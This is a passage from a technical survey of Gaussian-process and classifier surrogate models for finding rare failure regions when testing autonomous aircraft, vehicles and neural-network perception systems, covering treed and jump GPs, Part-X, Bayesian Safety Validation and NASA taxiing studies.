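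Non-stationary models have an advantage after the first failure is found. A stationary GP may have to cut its length scale to almost zero everywhere, while a non-stationary model can shorten it only around the failure and keep useful predictions elsewhere. This is a drawback when testers are looking for further pockets of failure, because the model again predicts almost no chance of failure in the other untested gaps. The stationary GP's short length scale at least leaves its predictions uncertain in every untested scenario.

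### Putting the roughness in beforehand

Testers don't have to learn everything from scores. If engineers know where the software changes its behaviour, they can shorten ℓ there before the first run. In the example above, reducing ℓ from 0.2 to 0.02 at the midpoint raised the predicted chance of failure from practically zero to 13%.

This is realistic when a threshold acts directly on something the tester varies. A tester who had read the Airbus software's specification could have shortened the length scale for delays near 1.2 seconds between sensor spikes, even without suspecting a fault in the logic. The tester could also have placed tests at those delays without a special kernel. The kernel is more useful when the danger also depends on other parameters, because the search can then select which combinations to try near the threshold.

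Locating the jump in the scenario space is much harder when the threshold applies to a quantity that arises during the run. An underwater vehicle may head home when its calculated fuel reserve falls below a limit. The limit is a single number in the code, but the reserve depends on the tide, the current and every earlier detour, so the corresponding surface in the scenario space is unknown. In the collision-avoidance prototype for unmanned aircraft, a tester who knows how the software represents angles can find the jump at π, but would also have to know which starting positions lead to it more than two minutes later.

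Knowing only that thresholds exist somewhere is even less useful. Yang and colleagues recommend their method when a tester expects sharp changes but doesn't know where they are. For a tester who isn't sure there are any, they suggest checking after the first batch whether the estimated slope is large anywhere compared with its uncertainty. That check would find nothing if every test in the first batch passed with the same score. The tester could still assume a short length scale everywhere, but then every gap between tests would seem equally likely to contain a failure, and the search would go back to spreading its tests evenly.

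## Does splitting the scenario space into separate models help?

A GP with a non-stationary kernel is still a single model of the whole scenario space. A more drastic approach is to divide the space into regions and fit a separate GP to each, so that tests on one side of a jump don't affect predictions on the other. This works well when there are tests on both sides of the jump, but it helps much less with finding a small failure region that every test has missed.

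### Removing the correlation across a jump

In the earlier example of four tests that score +1, +1, −1 and −1, a single squared-exponential GP predicts 1.43 midway between the two passing tests. If we place a boundary between the middle two tests and set the covariance across it to zero, the prediction at that point depends only on the two passing tests and falls to 1.03, with a standard deviation of 0.044. If the true score there is +1, the error is less than one standard deviation, compared with about 40 for the single GP.

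Splitting also makes the uncertainty beside the jump more realistic. Midway between the last pass and the first failure, the single GP has a standard deviation of about 0.007. The split model's is 0.12, because it has to extrapolate from the tests on one side. A search that favours uncertain scenarios will therefore put more tests beside the boundary.

A continuous prediction must miss by at least half the height of a jump. A split model doesn't have this limit because its prediction can jump too. But it has to estimate where the boundary is, and its predictions between the estimated and the true boundary miss by the whole height of the jump.

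### Treed Gaussian processes

A *treed GP* uses a decision tree to divide the scenario space into pieces. It splits the space in two at a threshold on one parameter, such as a current speed of 1.5 m/s, and can then split either part again on any parameter. Each final piece, or *leaf*, has its own GP with its own settings, fitted only to the tests inside it. The program estimates the tree and the GPs together, so the data determine how many leaves there are.

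The tree's cuts all run parallel to the axes of the scenario space, which suits a threshold on something the tester varies directly, such as the delay between two sensor spikes, but is awkward for a decision that depends on a combination of parameters. For example, an underwater vehicle that turns back when its fuel runs low will turn back at a shorter distance in a stronger current. The boundary therefore slants across the distance and current axes, and the tree has to approximate it with a staircase. If the boundary is the diagonal of a square, a staircase of 25 equal steps puts 1% of the square on the wrong side and needs 50 leaves, or 500 tests at ten tests per leaf.

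Park (2021), in *Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions*, makes the same objection to trees, that curved boundaries produce many small pieces with only a few tests in each. Estimating the tree also takes a lot of computation. Other methods use polygonal cells, which, according to Adjetey and She (2025) in *Mind the Jumps*, work well with two parameters but become much slower with more.

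### NASA's flight-control study

A 2012 study by He, Lee and Davies, *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation*, was an early trial of treed GPs on flight-control software. They reasoned that because aerospace systems obey physics, small changes in conditions mostly have small effects, but that shock waves and autopilot modes create discontinuities. A treed GP can fit a different model on either side of each discontinuity.

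The system was an early prototype of NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, whose neural networks learn in flight how to keep a damaged aircraft stable. Every run began at the same altitude and speed, and the pilot commanded all three axes fully one way for a second, then fully the other way for a second. The study varied the gains on the stick and rudder, a damping coefficient, the controller's own gains and the networks' learning rates. The simulator was deterministic. A run ended early if the aircraft became unstable, which happened in 569 of the 967 runs.

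He and colleagues fitted their models to 867 runs and predicted the time to failure in the other 100. A treed GP fitted to all the runs at once was wrong by 369 time steps on average. Each step is a hundredth of a second, and a successful run counts as 1,901 steps. When they separated failures from successes before fitting, the average error was 34 steps on the 62 test runs that failed.

That tenfold improvement overstates the gain, because the second figure holds only if we already know which runs fail. The classifier got 11 of the 100 test runs wrong, missing three failures and raising eight false alarms. Most failures came within 280 steps, so each mistake puts the prediction off by around 1,700 steps. Including these mistakes, the average error would be roughly 200 steps, which is still clearly better than 369.

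Somewhat surprisingly, the tree didn't separate the failures from the successes by itself. The boundary may have depended on combinations of gains that are hard to capture by splitting on one parameter at a time, but the study doesn't examine this.

The study also provides little evidence about rare failures, since more than half the runs failed. In one analysis, He and colleagues divided the failures into three classes by how long the aircraft lasted. The rarest class had 71 runs, and the classifier mislabeled all five test cases from that class. They attribute these errors to the small number of training runs, which seems right, but a failure pocket would supply far fewer than 71.

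### Jump Gaussian processes

Park's *jump GP* avoids dividing the whole space. It makes a separate local model for each scenario whose score it has to predict:

1. Take the tests nearest to the prediction point, for example the closest 25.
2. Draw a straight boundary through this neighbourhood. To get a starting direction, fit a sloping plane to the local scores. Near a jump the plane slopes across the boundary, so the boundary should lie at right angles to the slope.
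3. Give each side its own GP, and set the covariance between tests on opposite sides to zero.
4. Adjust the boundary and the GP settings together until the observed scores are as probable as possible. An abrupt switch between sides gives the optimiser no slope to follow, so the program uses a very steep smooth curve in its place.
5. Predict from the tests on the same side as the prediction point, and ignore the rest.
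6. Fit an ordinary local GP to the whole neighbourhood as well, and keep whichever of the two models makes the scores more probable.

The last step matters away from any boundary, where ignoring half the neighbours would waste good data.

A curved boundary is nearly straight over a short distance, so a jump GP can follow it without approximating it in steps. Park tried the method on four functions of two inputs, each with 500 noisy tests. Close to the boundaries, its average error was about half that of an ordinary local GP. The ratio of the errors to the predicted standard deviations was about the same for both methods, so the jump GP's predictions were more accurate but its uncertainty estimates were no more reliable.

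The method performed worse near a sharp corner and in a narrow region with another region on either side, because a single straight line can't separate the local tests correctly there. Park suggests smaller neighbourhoods or curved boundaries.

A failure pocket is an even harder case because passing scenarios surround it. With 500 tests spread over a square, the 25 nearest to a given point cover a circle about a quarter as wide as the square. A pocket much smaller than this circle fits inside one neighbourhood, and a line through the pocket leaves passing tests on both sides.

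### Two variants from 2025

To get the benefits of a jump GP without estimating everything at once, Flowers and colleagues built a *modular* version that works in separate steps. It first sorts the scores into a high group and a low group, ignoring the test locations. It then trains a classifier to predict the group from the location, and gives the predicted probability to an ordinary GP as an extra input. Two tests on opposite sides of a jump may be close together in the original space, but the extra input moves them apart, so the kernel correlates them less.

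Most of the experiments combined this with local GPs, each using the neighbourhood size, between 12 and 160 tests, that best predicted the nearest known score. Each repetition held out a tenth of the data for testing.

| Problem | Inputs | Data points | Repetitions in which the modular version had the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom, two regions with curved edges | 2 | 10,201 | 96 of 100 |
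| Star, two regions with an angular edge | 2 | 10,201 | 76 of 100 |
| Modified Michalewicz, a test function with added jumps | 4 | 100,000 | 27 of 30 |
| Simulated factory transport | 4 | 9,503 | 95 of 100 |

The gains are consistent but not always large. In one illustration on Phantom, with scores scaled from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.154 for an ordinary GP and 0.121 for the modular version. On the factory problem, an ordinary GP did about as well as the original jump GP, and the modular version was only slightly better. Flowers and colleagues explain that even 9,500 runs are sparse in four dimensions, so the nearest tests may be too far away to give a good prediction. Many mission simulators have more than four parameters and far fewer runs.

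With a smooth classifier and a single GP, the modular version's predictions are still continuous, so the error of half a jump remains somewhere near the boundary. Assuming two groups is also a strong assumption. Suppose a vehicle clears an obstacle by 8 m on one route and 18 m on another, and a single test ends in a collision, scored as −10 m. If each route has many tests, the two groups will probably be the two routes, and the collision will be grouped with the 8 m runs.

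Adjetey and She's version, published in December 2025, is a *robust local GP* that treats neighbours from across a boundary as outliers. The fit can cancel the influence of a limited number of neighbours by subtracting an adjustment from their scores. By default, that limit is the number of neighbours whose scores lie unusually far from the local median.

For a scenario near a complicated boundary, the prediction error was 2.85 when the model could adjust 10% of the neighbours, 0.35 at 30%, and 0.31 with the default rule. On real data the results were more mixed:

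- On readings from corrosion sensors, its mean squared error was 42% lower than a treed GP's and 15% lower than that of a jump GP with straight boundaries.
- On an electron-microscope image with 17,519 points, it tied with the jump GP at 0.14, and the treed GP had 0.18.
- On 52 experiments in growing carbon nanotubes, it had 1.05, and both the treed GP and the jump GP had 1.10.
- On protein levels in cancer cells, the treed GP's error was about 6% lower than the robust version's.

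The robust jump GP's clearest advantage is that it still runs with many inputs. Adjetey and She built test functions with 10 to 500 inputs, each with one flat boundary slanting across the space. At ten inputs, treed GPs could take several hours. The standard jump GP had a mean squared error of 7.62 at that size, compared with 5.57 for the robust version. Beyond ten inputs, standard jump GPs became unstable, while the robust version took less than half a second per prediction throughout.

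But cancelling outliers can hide the failures a tester is looking for. Suppose 24 of 25 neighbours score +8 m and one collides at −10 m. The median is +8 m, so the fit treats the collision as an outlier and cancels it. The model then predicts about +8 m throughout the neighbourhood, including at the scenario that has just failed. Adjetey and She designed the method for accurate prediction and leave the choice of new tests to future work.

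### How Part-X divides the space

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) combines separate GPs with a search for failures. It is designed to estimate how likely it is that a system has no failures if the budget runs out before one is found, which most falsification tools don't do. The method divides the scenario space into boxes, decides whether the system passes or fails in each one, and estimates the total volume in which the system fails.

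The search repeats these steps:

1. Cut every undecided box into equal parts, usually two, across a parameter chosen at random.
2. Bring each new box up to a minimum number of tests, and fit a GP with a squared-exponential kernel to them. Then add more tests by expected improvement.
3. Draw random points in the box and calculate the interval m(x) ± 1.96·s(x) at each. Record the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit, and average them over several sets of points.
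4. If the lowest limit is above zero, with an allowance for sampling error, classify the box as satisfying the requirement. If the highest limit is below zero, classify it as violating. Otherwise, leave it undecided.
5. Share a further batch of tests among the classified boxes, in proportion to each one's average predicted chance of failure. If the new results contradict a classification, reopen the box.

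The search ends when the budget runs out or when it has classified every box that is still large enough to cut. Part-X can then report the failure volume cautiously, by adding up the violating and undecided boxes, or it can count only the places where the local GPs predict failure.

Pedrielli and colleagues first tried it on three standard test functions, shifted so that they were negative over about 41%, 8% and 17% of their spaces. They ran 5,000 tests per search and repeated each experiment 50 times. The GP-based estimates were within 1% of those from a large random sample on two functions and about 4% higher on the third. The cautious figure was less useful. It was three to four times too large on the function with the smallest negative region, because so many boxes near the edge remained undecided.

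Pedrielli and colleagues say they use separate GPs partly because scores can be discontinuous, but their three test functions are all smooth polynomials. The results show that Part-X measures volumes accurately, but not that it handles discontinuities.

### The F-16 problem

The other experiment used simplified software that automatically steers an F-16 away from the ground. The inputs were the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the score was its lowest altitude over the next 15 seconds. The table compares 50 Part-X searches, each of 5,000 runs, with 50 random batches of the same size.

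| Starting altitude | Part-X searches that found a crash | Random batches that found a crash | Lowest altitude found by Part-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 | 50 | −38.5 ft |
| 2,338.0 ft | 35 | 15 | −0.4 ft |
| 2,338.2 ft | 23 | 6 | −0.2 ft |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 | 0 | −0.04 ft |
| 2,338.5 ft | 0 | 0 | +0.06 ft |
| 2,350 ft | 0 | 0 | +11.6 ft |
| 2,400 ft | 0 | 0 | +61.7 ft |

At 2,338.0 ft, the success rate of the random batches implies that about one scenario in 14,000 ends in a crash. Random testing would need about 17,000 runs to match the 70% success rate that Part-X reached with 5,000. So Part-X can find a very small failure region with less than a third as many runs as random sampling.

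This region is small, but it isn't a failure pocket in the sense used here. The lowest altitude rises by almost one foot for each extra foot of starting altitude, so the rare crashes at 2,338 ft lie at the bottom of the same dip that produces many crashes at 2,300 ft. Nearby scenarios clear the ground by only a little, and expected improvement can follow those shrinking margins to the crash.

When the search finds no crash, Part-X still gives an estimate. At 2,338.5 ft it reported a tiny failure volume with an interval that included zero, and at 2,400 ft it reported zero. Pedrielli and colleagues call the first kind of result inconclusive and leave the engineer to decide whether to continue. Such an estimate is more informative than none, but an interval that includes zero does not rule out crashes. The interval at 2,338.0 ft also included zero, and 35 of the searches there had found real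 crashes.

### How a pocket can end up in a safe box

Part-X assumes that the score is locally continuous, meaning that the space consists of regions with positive volume and the score is smooth within each one. A vehicle that scores −10 m in one pocket and +8 m everywhere else meets this condition, since the pocket is one region and everything else is another. However, the regions can be arbitrarily small, and their borders need not match those of the boxes, which Part-X cuts into equal parts without regard to where the score jumps.

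Suppose a pocket fills a thousandth of a box, and Part-X runs 20 tests at random points in the box. There is a 98% chance that all 20 miss the pocket and return +8 m. If they do, the GP estimates a mean of +8 m and a variance of zero. The lower limit is then +8 m throughout the box, so Part-X classifies the whole box, including the pocket, as satisfying the requirement. Fixing the signal standard deviation in advance wouldn't necessarily prevent this. The lower limit was still +0.91 midway between the earlier passing tests that scored +1.

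The classification also makes the mistake less likely to be corrected, because Part-X gives classified boxes new tests in proportion to their predicted chance of failure. If another classified box has an average predicted chance of 1%, that box gets nearly the whole batch. If every box passes in the same way, Part-X meets one of its stopping conditions, perhaps with most of its test budget unused.

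When too few runs remain for another full round, the method spreads them over the boxes in proportion to volume, which is a useful safeguard. If 500 runs remain and the failure pocket covers one in 8,000 scenarios, the chance of hitting it is about 6%. A single hit would reopen the box.

Pedrielli and colleagues say openly that they cannot eliminate misclassified volume, even with unlimited testing. They offer limits on its size instead. For a box with n tests, their proof starts from a general result in learning theory: with probability at least 1 − α, the misclassified share of the box is at most

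(ln(1/P) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n

where P is a probability that comes from the box's GP. In the most favourable case, P = 1, and with α = 0.05 the limit is about 50% for 20 tests and 1.8% for 1,000. Getting it down to 0.01% would take about 290,000 tests in that one box. The proof also assumes that the GP's settings are known and that the first tests in each box pass cross-validation. Identical passing scores would pass that check easily.

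### Discovered and undiscovered jumps

The methods differ a lot in how they handle a jump that the tests have already found, but much less in whether they help find one.

| Method | Does it model a discovered jump well? | Does it make an undiscovered pocket easier to find? |
|---|---|---|
| Treed GP | Yes, if the boundary runs parallel to an axis and each side has enough tests | No, passing tests with equal scores give it no reason to cut |
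| Jump GP | Yes, for long and fairly straight boundaries | No, it predicts a pass from passing neighbours |
| Modular jump GP | Yes, if the scores form two clear levels | No, any groups it finds are among passing scores |
| Robust local GP | Yes, if most neighbours lie on the right side | No, and it may cancel the first failing test |
| Part-X | Fairly well, by cutting boxes ever smaller around it | Only if nearby scores dip, as in the F-16 problem |

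As with non-stationary kernels, modelling one pocket well can make the others harder to find. Suppose more tests around a failure let a treed GP give that pocket its own leaf. The tests in the other leaves all have the same passing score, so a model fitted by maximum likelihood predicts zero chance of failure there.

Separate models help when passing scores vary. A box with uneven scores gets a GP with a larger variance or a shorter length scale, so the box stays undecided and receives more tests. A single stationary GP would spread that extra uncertainty over the whole space. If margins shrink near a failure, or if modes with rough behaviour also tend to contain failures, the extra tests go where failures are more likely.

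Without such signs, a tester could refuse to call any box safe until that box has had enough random tests to reveal a pocket of a given size. If a pocket fills one scenario in 8,000, the tester needs 24,000 random tests over the whole space for a 95% chance of finding it. If the tester cuts the space in half, the pocket fills one scenario in 4,000 in the half that contains it, and each half needs 12,000 tests. The total is still 24,000, and it stays the same for any number of equal boxes, as long as the pocket fits inside one of them.

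## Do classifier surrogates avoid the problem?

Unlike a split model, which still predicts scores, a *classifier surrogate* predicts only the outcome, such as pass or fail, so the size of a jump no longer matters. A score that drops from +8 m to −10 m and a score that falls gradually through zero produce the same boundary between passes and failures. Because every failure counts the same, the prediction can't overshoot, and one very low score can't inflate the uncertainty everywhere.

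But a classifier also discards the margin, which measures how close each test came to failure. In the F-16 experiments, Part-X found very rare crashes by following shrinking altitudes. Pass/fail labels would not have distinguished a flight that cleared the ground by a foot from one that cleared it by 500 ft. Discarding the margins loses little around a failure pocket, because they give no warning there. That leaves open whether a classifier makes the pocket any easier to find.

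### A smooth function behind the classes

*GP classification* is the closest relative of the models discussed so far. It assumes a hidden function g(x), which can take any value, and gives it an ordinary GP with an ordinary kernel. A *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve, then turns g into a probability:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(x)))

Here P(x) is the chance that scenario x fails. It is 50% when g is 0, about 95% when g is 3, and about 5% when g is −3.

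Tests reveal the outcomes but never g itself, so the exact formulas for a GP's mean and variance no longer apply, and programs have to approximate. Ghosh, Gavaghan and Mirams (2018), in *Gaussian process emulation for discontinuous response surfaces*, use *expectation propagation*, which replaces the information from each test with a bell curve and adjusts the curves in turn until they settle. If g then has mean m and standard deviation s at an untested scenario, the predicted chance of failure is approximately

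Φ(m / √(1 + s²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With m = −3, the chance of failure is about 2% if s is 1 and 28% if s is 5. Greater uncertainty about g therefore moves the prediction toward 50%.

Classifier surrogates still depend on an assumption of smoothness, which now applies to g. Neighbouring scenarios have similar values of g and so similar predicted chances of failure. A passing test still lowers the predicted chance of failure nearby, and the length scale still determines how far that effect reaches.

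Other classifiers use different rules to predict outcomes between tests. A *support vector machine* places the boundary where it leaves the widest margin between the two classes, usually after a kernel has transformed the inputs, so the boundary tends to run about midway between a pass and a nearby failure. A *tree ensemble* combines many decision trees, each of which divides the inputs into boxes and fits a simple pattern, often a constant outcome, within each box. A nearest-neighbour classifier, like the one in the defence guidance, treats nearby scenarios as having the same outcome. All of these can represent an abrupt boundary, but none has a basis for predicting a failure in an untested region surrounded by passes.

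### Automated driving

Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, chose GP classification because support vector machines don't inherently provide a measure of confidence and nearest-neighbour classifiers are unreliable close to a boundary. They simulated a car with a radar sensor approaching the end of a traffic jam in a bend of 50 m radius. They varied the car's speed from 40 to 70 km/h, the speed of the last car in the jam from 5 to 20 km/h, and the angle covered by the radar from 10 to 25 degrees. The classifier predicted whether the cars would collide.

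The classifier used a squared-exponential kernel, with 90 runs for training and 10 for testing. It got all ten test runs right with random sampling and nine right with Latin hypercube sampling, where the one error was a scenario on the boundary. Ten test runs are too few to establish much, since a classifier that is wrong on a quarter of all scenarios would still get all ten right about 6% of the time.

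The shift in the estimated boundary is more informative. The two classifiers trained on 90 runs produced boundaries up to 4.5 units apart, on a scale that mixes km/h and degrees. With 900 runs each, the largest distance fell to 1.25. GP classification can therefore locate a boundary quite precisely if the boundary is as large as this one, which divides the whole scenario space into collisions and safe runs. The experiment doesn't test whether the method would find a small separate region.

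Batsch and colleagues suggest adding near misses as a separate class in future work. This would restore some of the lost warning in cases where margins shrink before a failure.

### Bayesian Safety Validation

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, by researchers at Stanford University and the aircraft company Xwing, describes a full search built around a classifier. The method, BSV, avoids the approximations of GP classification. It codes a pass as a small chance of failure ε and a failure as 1 − ε, then takes the *logit* of each, log(p/(1 − p)), which reverses the sigmoid. With ε = 0.01, a pass becomes −4.6 and a failure +4.6. BSV fits an ordinary GP to these values and applies the sigmoid to the result, with a further constant controlling how steep the sigmoid is.

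The kernel is the rough Matérn 1/2, with the length scale and signal standard deviation both fixed at about 0.905. The assumed mean of the hidden function is zero, so before any test the model assigns every scenario a 50% chance of failure.

BSV also needs a function w(x) for how likely each scenario is in service. If s(x) is the GP's standard deviation, t is the number of the round and α is a constant, the search adds three tests in each round:

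1. *Uncertainty exploration* picks the scenario with the highest s(x) · w(x)^(1/(αt)).
2. *Boundary refinement* picks the one with the highest (P(x)(1 − P(x)) + 0.1·s(x)) · w(x)^(1/(αt)).
3. *Failure region sampling* draws a scenario at random from the region where P(x) plus a small multiple of s(x) is at least 0.5, favouring scenarios that are likely in service.

The exponent 1/(αt) shrinks as the search goes on, so the first two rules start with likely conditions and gradually spread over the whole space. Because BSV fixes the kernel settings, s(x) depends only on where tests have been run. A third of the budget therefore always goes to exploration, however confident the predictions become.

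The second rule also explores, at least in large untested areas. The term P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25 when P is one half, which happens both on a known boundary and far from any test. But the rule does little to explore narrow gaps between tests. Midway between two passing tests 0.1 apart, its value before weighting by w is only about 0.02.

In one of three artificial test problems with two inputs, the system fails in two separate squares that together fill about 5% of the input space. After 999 runs, BSV's estimate of the failure probability was off by 0.7%. Four designs that chose their runs without using earlier results, fitted with the same GP, were off by between 17% and 27%.

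With a budget of only 90 runs on the same problem, the researchers tried the rules separately and in combination:

| Rules used | Runs that failed | Error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 94% |
| Failure region sampling | 71% | 22% |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 19% | 18% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Boundary refinement alone tends to stay with the first failure region it finds. Exploration alone estimated the failure probability almost as well as all three rules together, but it found far fewer failures. The other rules are therefore more useful to a tester who wants many examples to fix than to one who wants to know how much of the space fails.

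In another of the problems, random sampling from the operating conditions produced no estimate of the failure probability within 252,500 runs. About a third of scenarios spread evenly over the space failed, so the failures were not confined to a small pocket. They were rare because those conditions are unlikely in service. BSV found them easily, which is useful evidence that it can find failures in unlikely conditions, but not that it can find small failure regions.

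### Detecting a runway

The researchers then applied BSV to a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. They varied the approach angle from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, and generated each image in a flight simulator. A run failed if the network did not find the runway.

Of 999 runs, 571 failed. Weighting the runs by how likely each approach is in service gave an estimated failure probability of 0.58%, so the same number of random samples from the same conditions would have found only about six failures. The search found several separate failure regions and the most likely failure. The researchers report that the method was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

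The estimate settled after just over 400 runs. Nobody knows the true value, but an undiscovered failure region seems less likely than usual because the 999 tests cover two inputs densely. If spread evenly, the tests would be about 0.2 degrees and 0.12 nautical miles apart. The researchers suggest adding roll angle, time of day, weather and different runways, which would spread the same number of tests much more thinly.

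### NASA's framework for neural-network aircraft

In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues tested a neural network that taxis an aircraft along a runway. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a simple controller steers accordingly. Their tool, SYSAI, uses an ensemble of trees that can predict either a number or a class. Each new result changes the trees only near that test, and SYSAI measures uncertainty by how much the trees disagree. It concentrates its search on the edges of the safe region.

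Several of the weaknesses found would have been hard to guess. The success rate fell sharply in the early afternoon, when the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. A black square on the camera image, representing dirt on the lens, did little harm in most positions but severely degraded the steering in a few, mainly near the horizon and the front wheel.

Sensitive positions like these resemble small failure regions, and they are easy to map because only two coordinates vary. Mapping them would be much harder if brightness, contrast, time of day and starting position varied along with the dirt. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann report that each run takes about three minutes because the simulator works in real time. At that rate, 24,000 random runs would take about 50 days on one simulator.

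One of the two networks steered better overall but was more sensitive to dirt, so a monitor uses the maps to switch to the other network when dirt appears in a dangerous position.

SYSAI can use pass-or-fail results, but the taxiing system shows the value of keeping the measurements too. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu varied the distance from the centre line at which a run counts as a failure. At 30 ft almost every run failed, at 40 ft about half did, and at 50 ft they all passed. A tester who had stored only the outcomes at 50 ft would have seen no sign of a weakness. With the recorded distances, the tester can change the limit afterwards without new runs.

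### Classifying first and predicting the score second

A two-stage model first predicts which *regime*, or type of behaviour, a scenario belongs to, and then predicts the score with a regression fitted only to tests from that regime. NASA's earlier flight-control study followed the same order.

Ghosh and colleagues developed their version for a simulated heart cell. Each heartbeat involves an electrical pulse in the cell, and drugs can change the pulse's duration by blocking the channels that carry the current. The four inputs were the remaining strengths of four channels, each between 0 and 1. The simulation has three regimes: the pulse never starts, it starts and ends normally, or it starts and never ends. Duration is defined only in the normal regime, and it jumps at the edges of that regime.

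They trained one GP classifier for each regime against the other two and chose the regime with the highest probability. A separate GP predicted the duration in the normal regime. They selected new runs for the classifier at inputs where the two most likely regimes had nearly equal probabilities. For the regression, they selected inputs with the greatest uncertainty and discarded any run that turned out not to be normal.

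With randomly chosen runs, the classifier's error fell steeply up to about 4,000 training runs, then more slowly. The regression's error reached its minimum at 10,000 runs. Choosing the runs adaptively reduced both errors faster. With about 5,000 training runs in total, the model assigned 1.6% of 100,000 test cases to the wrong regime, and its predicted durations in the normal regime were off by 2.9 ms on average. A look-up table with interpolation, built from the same number of runs, had errors of 14% and 18 ms.

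The average understates the errors near the boundary. In a trial with a high dose of the drug quinidine, 548 of 2,000 simulated cases had a pulse that never ended. The classifier missed 71 of them, which is 3.6% of all cases but 13% of the dangerous ones. Ghosh and colleagues suggest running the full simulation whenever the probabilities of the two most likely regimes differ by less than about 0.8. That would catch many doubtful cases near a known boundary, but not cases in a pocket that the classifier confidently assigns to the wrong regime.

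They could also name all three regimes before they started. Someone testing an autonomous vehicle may be able to list its modes too, but a classifier can't learn where a mode occurs until a run has entered it.

### When every test passes

In the earlier example, tests spaced 0.1 apart along a line all pass. With only one class in the data, a support vector machine has no boundary to fit and a decision tree makes no splits. A GP classifier still gives a probability of failure in every gap between tests, but that probability comes mostly from the prior.

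Suppose the hidden function varies so widely that the sigmoid acts almost like a switch, and that passes and failures are equally likely before any test. Let ρ be the correlation of the hidden function between the midpoint of a gap and either neighbouring test, and r its correlation between the two tests. If both tests pass, the chance that the midpoint fails is

(2 arccos ρ − arccos r) / (2π − 2 arccos r)

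with the angles in radians. The table gives this chance for two kernels, using only the two neighbouring tests.

| Length scale | Squared exponential | Exponential (Matérn 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 47% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 0.15% | 10% |
| 2 | about 1 in 800,000 | 2% |

At a length scale of 0.2, the squared-exponential classifier puts the chance of failure at the midpoint at about one in 700, whereas regression on scores of +1 gave one in 10¹¹³. The classifier is less confident because a pass reveals only the sign of the hidden function, not its distance from zero. This is an improvement on the regression, but the classifier's estimate ranges from almost one half to one in 800,000, and the passing tests can't be used to tell which figure is right.

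Fitting the length scale makes the problem worse. The probability that eleven tests all pass would be 1 in 2,048 if their outcomes were independent, but 1 in 2 if they were perfectly correlated. The maximum-likelihood length scale is therefore infinite, as it is for constant scores, and the predicted chance of failure drops to zero everywhere.

BSV avoids this collapse by fixing its settings, but its predictions then depend on the settings chosen. With its kernel, the predicted chance of failure in each gap is about 1 in 14,000 if ε is 0.01 and about 1 in 94,000 if ε is 0.001. BSV's overall estimate counts only scenarios where the predicted chance is at least 50%, so for this line it is exactly zero with either value of ε.

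### Designs that keep the probability honest

Predicted failure probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 1% of the scenarios given a 1% chance of failure do fail. Passing tests alone can't guarantee that a classifier is calibrated, but a tester can at least avoid relying on an arbitrary length scale.

A tester can reserve some runs for random scenarios, drawn independently of all earlier results. If n such runs all pass, the share of scenarios that fail is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, whatever the kernel. The tester can report this limit instead of the classifier's estimate of zero. With 999 runs, reserving a third gives a limit of 0.9%. Making all of them random lowers it to 0.3% but leaves none to refine boundaries. A limit of one in 8,000 takes 24,000 random runs. BSV's exploration runs don't count toward n, because its rule picks the most uncertain scenario instead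 of a random one. The limit covers the whole scenario space, so it doesn't show which gap is dangerous.

Alternatively, the tester can state the prior in terms of pockets. Suppose there is an even chance that the space contains one pocket, and that the pocket would fill exactly one of 8,000 equal cells. If tests in n different cells all pass, the chance that a pocket remains is

(1 − n/8,000) / (2 − n/8,000)

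The defence guidance implies 1,020 tests for the naval mission, which lower the chance only from 50% to 47%. Lowering it to 5% takes 7,579 tests, or nearly 95% of the cells.

Under this prior, each passing test rules out one cell and slightly raises the chance of failure in each untested cell, from 1 in 16,000 before testing to about 1 in 15,000 after 1,020 tests. A GP classifier instead treats each pass as evidence that neighbouring scenarios are safer, which is justified only if the outcome varies smoothly through the space.

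## Can data from inside the controller reveal what sampling misses?

A simulator can usually record how close the software came to behaving differently, which a passing score doesn't show. It can log which mode was active at each moment, which rules fired, and how far each measured quantity stayed from the threshold that would have caused a switch. These records take almost no extra computing, and a surrogate can learn from them even when every run has the same score.

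### Distances to untriggered thresholds

Suppose a tester runs five missions with an underwater vehicle that passes 300 m from a forbidden zone whenever it follows its planned route. If its fuel reserve falls below 10%, it heads straight home through the zone and the mission fails. If the current is above 1.7 m/s, it skips the farthest waypoint and has fuel to spare.

| Current | Distance from the zone | Rule that fired | Lowest fuel reserve |
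|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 300 m | None | 35.0% |
| 0.5 m/s | 300 m | None | 32.5% |
| 1.0 m/s | 300 m | None | 25.0% |
| 1.5 m/s | 300 m | None | 12.5% |
| 2.0 m/s | 300 m | Skip the waypoint | 40.0% |

A GP fitted to the distances by maximum likelihood would predict no chance of failure anywhere. But the first four fuel readings lie on a parabola that reaches 10% at about 1.58 m/s. A run at 1.6 m/s would leave 9.4% of the fuel and reveal the failure pocket, which extends from 1.58 to 1.7 m/s.

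The tester also needs the record of which rule fired, to see that the fifth vehicle was behaving differently and leave that run out of the fit. A fourth-degree polynomial through all five readings never falls below 12%, so it misses the pocket.

The gain can be much larger when a failure needs several conditions at once. In the earlier example, three conditions each hold on 5% of a range, and finding them together takes about 24,000 random runs. In a Latin hypercube of 30 runs, each condition would hold in one or two runs on average. A tester who has logged the conditions separately, and can tell which variable drives each one, can combine the three dangerous values in the next run. The distances to the thresholds help to identify those variables. However, many programming languages stop evaluating "A and B and C" at the first false part, so the tester may have to add code that records the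 others.

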